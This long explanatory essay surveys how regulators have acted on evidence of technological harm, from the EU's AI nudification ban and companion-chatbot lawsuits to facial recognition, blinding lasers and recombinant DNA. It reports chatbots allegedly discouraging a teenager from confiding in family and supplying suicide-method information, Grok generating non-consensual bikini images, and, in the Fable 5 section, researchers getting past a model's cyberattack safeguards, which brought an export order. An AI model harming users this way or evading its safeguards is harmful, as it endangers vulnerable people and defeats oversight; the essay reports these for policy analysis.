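The ban may not cover many of the pictures that caused the scandal, because the law exempts changes to an image that do not expose more of a person's intimate parts, and a bikini normally covers them. AI Forensics had argued in January that a narrow focus on sexually explicit content would miss harm such as a picture that puts a woman in a bikini or removes a Muslim woman's hijab. The narrower definition is easier for companies and courts to apply. It also makes the estimates of 1.8 million and three million images a poor guide to how many the ban would have prevented.

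### Why the EU acted quickly

The evidence was unusually easy to collect and understand. Grok posted its images in public, so researchers could count them without help from xAI. Each image was itself the harm and appeared under Grok's name, so finding the cause did not require comparing groups of people over several years.

Politicians could also identify with the victims. UA.News reported that Grok's images included one of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The Austrian MEP Lena Schilling, who campaigned for the ban, was a victim of AI-generated nude images in 2026. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated images of themselves online, while 22 appeared on pages that put links to AI tools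 beside their biographies or portraits. The study came out in October, too late to influence the vote, but some MEPs must have known about the problem from experience.

Hardly anybody defended using AI image editors to undress people without their consent. People had condemned secretly made or stolen nude pictures long before AI, and X itself claimed to have "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. A company could comply without giving up much, since an image editor that refuses to do this is still useful for nearly everything else.

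The bill also had a deadline. Unless it took effect first, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that helps to choose job applicants, would begin to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies and many governments wanted to postpone those duties, and the amending law entered into force on 27 July. Anyone who disliked the nudification ban had to consider whether disputing it would endanger the postponement. The expiry of section 215 had put similar pressure on defenders of American surveillance in 2015.

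The same law also postponed protection from other harms. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products under EU safety law begin on 2 August 2028. Companies with image generators already on the market got four more months to mark their output as artificial. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish MEP who led the negotiations with McNamara, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". An applicant whom software wrongly rejects may never find out, so this kind of harm leaves fewer records, and newspapers have no image to describe.

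The EU's response looks slower if we start counting before Grok. Nudification apps first became popular in 2017, and school cases drew attention to them in 2023. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) found that ten of the leading websites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025. Most belonged to obscure operators. Grok brought the same abuse to a large social network with a famous owner, just as legislators were considering a suitable bill.

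### The first days of enforcement

An analysis by Agora Digitale Transformation and Indicator, a publication on digital deception, found that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still reachable on 2 December. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, specifies that the sites were accessible in at least two EU countries. Green MEPs commissioned the research, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). They had campaigned for the ban, but anyone can check the finding by trying to open the sites.

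The researchers uploaded a realistic AI-generated photograph to each of the ten sites, to avoid making a fake nude of a real person. The Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026) reports that no site rejected the picture, eight began to "undress" it without payment, and five delivered a nude image for free. Nine mentioned consent only in their terms of use, usually with a box to tick. Together, the sites had about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide.

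The only site that seemed to be down was the one governed by Estonian law. One site doesn't establish a pattern, but an operator in the EU has more to fear from an EU fine than an operator elsewhere. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 sites, so closing the largest would still leave many others.

Anonymous operators still depend on well-known companies. Eight of the ten sites let visitors log in with a Google account, all ten used Cloudflare's internet services, and at least five accepted payment through companies such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. The nudification ban applies to the tools' providers and users, so it does not directly oblige payment companies to stop serving the providers. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to add that duty.

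The Commission began with the companies that help people find the apps. On 2 December it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. It made these requests under the Digital Services Act. The answers could lead to an investigation and a fine, but a request does not mean a company has broken the law, according to tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes*.

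National authorities share responsibility for the ban with the Commission's AI Office, but some have not been set up yet. In Belgium, the telecoms regulator will probably take on this role, but parliament must first pass a law and has not scheduled the vote, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*. The Commission could eventually take a country to court for the delay, as Krone's *KI-Deepfakes* (2026) notes about Austria. Victims can go to court themselves in the meantime.

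Large companies are more likely to comply with the ban. Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, told Entrevue that it should at least force them to think harder about safeguards. The ban will have less effect on people who can download an image model and run it on their own computers, because closing an app does not remove the model behind it. The Next Web reports that AI Forensics also tested apps that users had put on Hugging Face and found that only 3% moderated their output.

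### Deaths linked to chatbots

Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend, partner or fictional character, have also led to binding rules, though weaker ones. Their conversations are private, and the worst harm critics attribute to them has many possible causes.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn her son into an emotional and sexual relationship, and that Character.AI had failed to protect him when he wrote about suicide.

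In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway did not rule on whether the chatbot had caused the death. She let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product, and declined to hold at that point that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no jury will decide what caused Setzer's death.

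Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August and quoted his conversations with ChatGPT in their complaint. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. In its November reply, OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it. These are all claims made in a lawsuit, and ChatGPT could have given both kinds of answer over several months.

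### What a single case can show about cause

Chat logs are much better evidence than most case reports. A doctor who suspects a drug caused harm may have to rely on the patient's memory of when she took it, whereas a log records every message and its time. It can show that a safeguard failed and how often the user had mentioned suicide by then. The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. If so, the company had information it could have acted on.

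Nobody can tell from a chat log what would have happened without the chatbot. As with the illnesses reported in women with breast implants, some of these deaths might have occurred anyway. People in distress look for someone to talk to, so some would have discussed suicide with a chatbot even if it had no effect on them. Cases in which a chatbot persuaded a teenager to call a helpline are also unlikely to come to lawyers' attention.

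A jury may consider a person's history and messages and decide that a chatbot probably contributed to his death. Its verdict would not establish how often chatbots contribute to deaths, which requires population studies that researchers have only begun to carry out.

### Meta's rules and the laws that followed

In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages, allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. The document did not show that any child had been harmed, but Meta's own staff had approved the rule, so the company could not blame it on a user or a technical fault.

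Senator Josh Hawley announced an inquiry the next day. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. Neither the inquiry nor the order restricted the products.

In October 2025, California Governor Newsom signed SB 243, a binding law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The bill was introduced in January 2025, before Raine's death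 and the report on Meta, so those events did not prompt it, though they may have helped it pass. Garcia had campaigned for the bill.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared that the bill could amount to a total ban for minors. The EU later accepted a similar test for nude images, but an image editor can refuse to produce nudity and remain useful. A company would find it much harder to guarantee that a chatbot will never say something harmful to a distressed child in a long conversation. SB 243 could pass on weaker evidence that chatbots cause harm because the reminders and referrals it requires place little burden on companies, even if chatbots turn out to be less dangerous than the lawsuits suggest.

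Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not human. In Congress, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify users' ages and make it a crime to offer chatbots that encourage minors to harm themselves or take part in sexual conduct. Critics object that every adult would have to prove their age to use a chatbot. The bill had not become law by October 2026.

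The day after the senators introduced their bill, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This went further than SB 243 required, but the company can reverse it, and its competitors made no such promise. Three months later, Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews products for families, tested Grok, a chatbot that also offers AI companions. It rated Grok unsafe for teenagers, partly because the chatbot was poor at identifying users under 18.

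## Tests of what a system can do

Common Sense Media could rate Grok unsafe for teenagers without finding a teenager it had harmed, but showing that a system can cause harm does not show that it has. Similarly, a locksmith who opens a lock in a workshop shows that the lock is weak, but predicting burglaries also requires knowing whether burglars have the same skill, whether they would choose that door, and whether they could have climbed through a window anyway.

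People who cite tests often skip these further steps. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, advise policymakers to ask what someone is claiming about a system, what the test measured, and whether the two match. Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Some developers have treated it as evidence of general scientific reasoning, which the test largely cannot support. Such claims can have legal effects because the EU's AI Act uses benchmark results to classify models by risk.

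### Facial recognition: who the software gets wrong

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so the researchers made their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by sex and by skin type, using a scale developed by dermatologists.

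The programs were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall. The averages hid very large differences in the error rates:

| | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The study tested how well software guesses a person's sex, which is a different task from identifying them, so it was indirect evidence about police use. The ACLU ran a more direct test in July 2018, using Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon objected that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold at 80%, whereas the company advised police to use 99%.

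The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, published a far larger test of identification in December 2019. It ran 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. The algorithms came from 99 developers, but Amazon did not submit its software. When the algorithms had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person, many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Several algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter. Some of the most accurate algorithms had hardly any gap between groups when searching a large database.

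The NIST results confirmed that the problem was widespread and that developers could reduce it. Although no law required them to, Microsoft, IBM and Megvii had already released new versions by August 2018, when Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the original test. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5%, Megvii's to 4.1% and IBM's to 17%.

### City bans and company promises

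In May 2019, seven months before NIST published its results, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The ordinance mentioned racial injustice, but also constant government monitoring, a danger that would exist however well the software worked. The city gave up little because its police were not using the technology at the time. Oakland followed that summer, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, in 2020. Portland also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

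The companies acted in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer. IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition, which it later extended indefinitely, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police until Congress passed a law. The main studies were by then six months to two years old, so the protests explain the timing better than any new test. Congress did not pass a law, and police could buy from other companies that had made no such promise.

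The first publicly known wrongful arrest was reported the same month. Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after facial recognition software matched his old driving licence photograph to a blurry video of a thief. He sued, and a 2024 settlement barred Detroit police from arresting anyone based solely on a facial recognition result. His case was evidence of actual harm, whereas the tests had shown only that harm was possible. The remedy was narrower than San Francisco's ban because it still lets the police use the software.

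### Clearview AI: when accuracy is the danger

In January 2020, The New York Times reported that Clearview AI had copied more than three billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube and other websites. A police officer could upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages where they had appeared. The company said more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used the service.

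Clearview could not answer this evidence by improving its software. Its algorithm later ranked among the most accurate in NIST's tests, but people objected to being in the database at all, and a more accurate search exposes them more. The ACLU sued in May 2020 under a 2008 Illinois law that requires companies to get people's consent before recording the geometry of their faces. In a settlement two years later, Clearview agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies and individuals nationwide, and to stop serving police in Illinois for five years. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022 under EU data protection law, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and denied that the law applied to it, so regulators have had trouble collecting the fines.

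Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has explicitly banned building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras. It has also banned real-time identification by police in public spaces, with some exceptions. Both bans apply regardless of how accurate the software is. The European Parliament voted in 2023 for a police ban without exceptions, but national governments insisted on several. Police may use real-time identification to search for missing people, trafficking victims and suspects in certain serious crimes, or to try to prevent an imminent attack. They normally need approval from a judge or independent authority first.

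In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's authorisation. The legislature gave that authorisation the next year, but only for software that had scored at least 98% in a NIST evaluation and performed about equally well across demographic groups. Campaigners had complained that the software made too many mistakes about Black people and women, and legislators responded by setting a standard for accuracy. Arguing mainly from error rates is therefore risky for anyone who wants a permanent ban, because the argument no longer applies once the software improves.

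Arguments about surveillance last longer, but they depend on how people weigh privacy against reducing crime, which can also change. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022, after a rise in murders. California's three-year ban on the technology in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023, and legislators did not renew it.

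### The order against Fable 5

The US government restricted a frontier model because of a test in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 runs on the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations that defend important computer systems. Fable 5 had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

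Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Amazon told Anthropic about it, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all companies' frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

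On Friday at about 1 p.m. in Washington, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so the order also covered many of Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationalities, and by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

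On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the department, examined the old and new safeguards. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

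In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models, and Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would block more harmless requests, and some customers soon complained about restrictions on ordinary programming, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts.

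### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). The government has not published that evaluation.

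Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had paused access, "this would have never happened". Anthropic's side says it received a sudden ultimatum with no details of the threat. Both accounts may be true, since a company that thinks a warning is mistaken could easily seem complacent to the officials who gave it.

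On the evening of the order, Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. It argued that the bypass was narrow, that other public models could do the same things, and that withdrawing products for such findings would "essentially halt" releases across the industry. It later tested whether eight less capable models could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report, and all eight did. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

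Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, so its own tests do not settle the matter. But Katie Moussouris, an outside security executive to whom it showed the Amazon report, called the government's reaction "way out of line" with the contents, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the order. Most of them had presumably not seen the report, though, and none had seen whatever information the government had. Nolan notes a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned it.

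Part of the disagreement was that Anthropic was describing what this bypass had unlocked, while officials were worried about what the underlying model could do if somebody found a better bypass. An official told Axios that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking*, distinguishes controls based on added risk from controls based on capability alone. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a strong defence if the test is added risk, but it is irrelevant if the test is capability alone, and nearly every frontier model might then qualify for control.

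Hoefer thinks the case for the capability approach is better than its critics admit, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. The government's mistake, if it was one, lasted 18 days, while the theft of a model's abilities could not be undone. This is a reasonable argument for a short pause while experts check a finding, but it is weaker if anyone can get the same help from a model that remains on sale. Hospitals, companies and security teams abroad also lost a tool they had been using, and some European politicians concluded that they could no longer depend on American AI.

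The Amazon report may have determined the order's timing more than its substance. Herrera and Nolan recount a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were already unhappy that Anthropic had offered Mythos to about 50 more organisations than they had approved, including a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of links to China. The administration had also been in a dispute with Anthropic for months over military use of its models. Sacks denied that the dispute had influenced the order, but outsiders cannot verify his denial.

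### Why it took only a day

The order came one day after Jassy's call, although the evidence was private and the company disputed it. By contrast, the EPA spent ten years preparing its asbestos ban, published its reasons and lost in court. Lutnick could act faster because the power already existed and he did not have to justify using it in public. Export rules let his department tell a single company, in a confidential letter, that it now needs a licence. Kessler told Congress that such a letter does not need approval from the other departments that review licence applications. Lutnick also cited a power over emerging technologies in a 2018 law. An expert quoted by Reuters said the department had never used that power before.

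It is less certain that the law allowed him to use these powers against a chatbot. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that someone who sends a question to Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model itself. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that a foreign company might collect enough answers to train a copy, but its rules have not treated a theoretical chance of obtaining a technology as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Another company sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the order a week later, which left a court little to decide.

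Anthropic can lose its product within a day, which is far too little time for a judge to examine the reasons. In the *Pfizer* case, experts had to assess the risk first, and the company could dispute their assessment in open court. On 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress sought something similar in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking Lutnick what tests lay behind the order, who had carried them out, and whether other models had the same capability. One of the four members was Jay Obernolte, co-author of the FRONTIER Act.

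The order has still influenced companies after it ended. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to approved partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not optimal. American nuclear operators faced a similar threat after Three Mile Island, but their regulator had also published rules in advance.

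Developers of frontier models have no such rules. Hoefer points out that CAISI already tests models before release, but that there is no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. The chip rule of November 2026 did not supply one, and it removed a never-enforced control on exporting the most advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, also complains that the government lacks remedies proportionate to the problem. The attack on Hugging Face a month later was real, yet it led to no binding federal rule. The government had restricted a model over what it might do if foreigners used it, because export law covers foreign access.

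### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

AI models do well on written biology tests, and some researchers fear they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. But laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to notice what has gone wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues in February 2026, measured what people could do in a laboratory.

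Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to work with either AI models or ordinary internet resources only. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus in a laboratory. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose the most striking result afterwards.

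Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the full workflow, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), and chance could easily explain the difference. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though this fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing success by about a quarter or increasing it more than two and a half times.

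The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it is not strong evidence that the models gave no help. So few people finished that if AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would still have failed to detect the effect about 70% of the time. The trial also tested beginners, and a trained biologist might get more help from a model because she could recognise a bad answer.

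The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. Participants' difficulties depended partly on what the models could explain and partly on how well people knew how to use them, and both have changed since. Developers therefore cannot fairly cite the trial as evidence that a 2026 model is safe, nor can campaigners assume that another trial would find a large effect. A new trial could test this, but the first took a summer to run and another six months to publish, and the models it tested were about a year old when Anthropic released Fable 5. Written tests take hours, so regulators who need an answer before a release will usually have to rely on them, even though the trial suggests that high scores can exaggerate what a beginner could do with the model.

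## Predictions of harm that has not happened

Governments have sometimes restricted a technology because of a prediction alone, as the United States did with CFC spray cans in 1978. In these cases, scientists could usually demonstrate part of the harm in a laboratory.

### Blinding lasers: a ban before the first battle

Armies have used lasers to measure the distance to targets since the 1960s, and later began using them to guide bombs. A laser can also destroy a person's sight in a fraction of a second, because the eye focuses the beam onto the retina. In the mid-1970s American companies began to develop lasers as weapons against optical equipment and eyes. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, cites estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on them by 1995 without fully fielding any. The military sent two types to the Gulf War in 1991 but did not use them,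 according to Human Rights Watch, a campaign group for which Peters was a consultant.

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. It tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalls that most governments then thought such weapons were science fiction. She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and attended the later negotiations.

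The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Laser specialists and eye doctors studied what laser weapons would do. Surgeons and psychiatrists then compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that a soldier would rather lose his sight than his life. Finally, 37 officials from 22 countries discussed the law. They disagreed about whether blinding soldiers was already illegal, but most favoured a specific rule.

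The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published its findings on laser weapons in 1993. A laser that only dazzles people at long range will permanently blind them at a shorter range. The weapons then in development could probably blind an unprotected eye from several hundred metres away, or from several kilometres if the person was looking through binoculars. No goggles could reliably protect against them. Sudden blindness often led to severe depression. The weapons were also small enough to spread widely.

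Doctors knew how lasers damage the retina, and at least two American service members had suffered laser injuries during the Gulf War. It was still a prediction that armies would buy and use weapons designed to cause such injuries.

An opportunity to restrict lasers came when governments agreed to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which they can add agreements, called protocols, on particular weapons. They wanted to discuss landmines, and considered lasers only because Sweden kept pressing them to. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers and only the United States openly opposed one.

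That spring Norinco, a Chinese company, offered a portable laser at an arms fair and claimed in a leaflet that it could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. In May Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress asked the defence secretary, William Perry, to support a ban. On 31 August the Army signed a $16.8 million contract for a rifle-mounted laser. The next day Perry announced that his department would prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently and would support the negotiations. His deputy cancelled the rifle laser on 5 October.

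Governments adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995. It came into force on 30 July 1998, according to the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). It covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if they have other functions. A person counts as blind if the loss of sight is incurable and seriously disabling, meaning they cannot see at 20 feet what others see at 200.

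| Action | Position under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Using a laser designed to blind people permanently | Forbidden |
| Transferring such a laser to another country or group | Forbidden |
| Making or storing such a laser | Allowed |
| Using a laser designed only to dazzle people temporarily | Allowed |
| Blinding someone accidentally with a rangefinder | No breach, but armies must take feasible precautions |
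| Aiming a laser at a soldier's binoculars | Disputed |

The dispute about binoculars arises because the protocol makes an exception for lasers used against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that the exception cannot apply to binoculars, since the beam leaves them unharmed and blinds the person holding them. An American Army lawyer read the protocol much more narrowly in November 1995, writing that it prohibited only the mass blinding of soldiers. Perry rejected that reading the following May.

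The protocol binds only the states that have joined it and provides for no inspections or penalties. The United States did not join until 2009.

### Why the laser ban succeeded

Armies gave up very little under the ban. Perry called other military lasers "absolutely vital", and the protocol did not restrict them. Whether the banned weapons had little military value is less clear. Peters quotes American military studies that called them "highly effective force multipliers", and the Army planned for about 2,500 rifle lasers. But soldiers could fight without these weapons and were afraid of facing them. The Marine Corps had warned that marines risked permanent blindness whenever they looked at the enemy through binoculars.

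Blindness also horrified people more than many other injuries. The cover of the ICRC's brochure showed First World War soldiers blinded by gas. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* calls the resulting law an apparent anomaly, because armies may still use lasers that burn people to death. It also disputes the ICRC's claim that nobody recovers from such blindness, since treatments are improving. Both are reasonable criticisms of the ban's logic, but they also suggest that the vividness of the injury helped get the ban adopted.

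The conference was useful because it had a set date and an established procedure. The talks on landmines collapsed in Vienna, so the laser protocol was the only new agreement delegates could reach that autumn. But the same forum can prevent an agreement, as it has with autonomous weapons.

### Autonomous weapons: the same forum since 2014

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anybody approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what, when or where it will attack, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Campaigners fear that such weapons will kill civilians and that nobody will be answerable for the deaths.

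About 100 countries want binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026). The CCW requires the consent of all 128 member states, so any of them can block a protocol. Ukraine, which is using drones in war, supported a protocol or was at least open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026).

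The latest review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026, after Russian objections to the procedure had forced some sessions to be cancelled. Governments agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument" but left open whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. In a UN committee the month before, 163 states had called for such a mandate.

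In 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presented the ban on blinding lasers as a model for banning autonomous weapons in advance. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, agreed that new regulation was needed but argued that the campaigners had overlooked crucial differences between the two technologies. Later events support her doubts. Blinding lasers were a single type of weapon that armies could do without, whereas autonomy can be added to many weapons and is especially valuable when an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator. Autonomous weapons also cause no distinctive injury like blindness.

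Autonomous weapons are no longer purely a prediction. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) refers to growing reports that armies are already testing and deploying them. However, public information often does not show how much a human was involved in a particular attack, so even deaths that have already occurred may be hard to attribute to autonomy.

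Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as happened with anti-personnel landmines in 1997 after the CCW had failed to ban them. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and several European countries that border Russia decided to leave it in 2025. A treaty without the main producers can still discourage other countries from using a weapon, but it does not bind the states that worry its supporters most.

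### Recombinant DNA: scientists restrict themselves

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and insert it into bacteria. Some wanted to use DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, has relatives that live in the human gut, and nobody knew whether an altered strain could escape and spread cancer.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. The group acknowledged that its concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Scientists appear to have followed the request, although it had no legal force.

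About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to resume most experiments with precautions that matched the estimated danger. For riskier work, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The participants thought a few experiments were too dangerous to attempt.

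The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the country's biological research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Researchers with NIH funding had to comply or risk losing it, but private companies did not have to comply. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to cover everyone but passed none of them. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines compulsory for all laboratories in the city.

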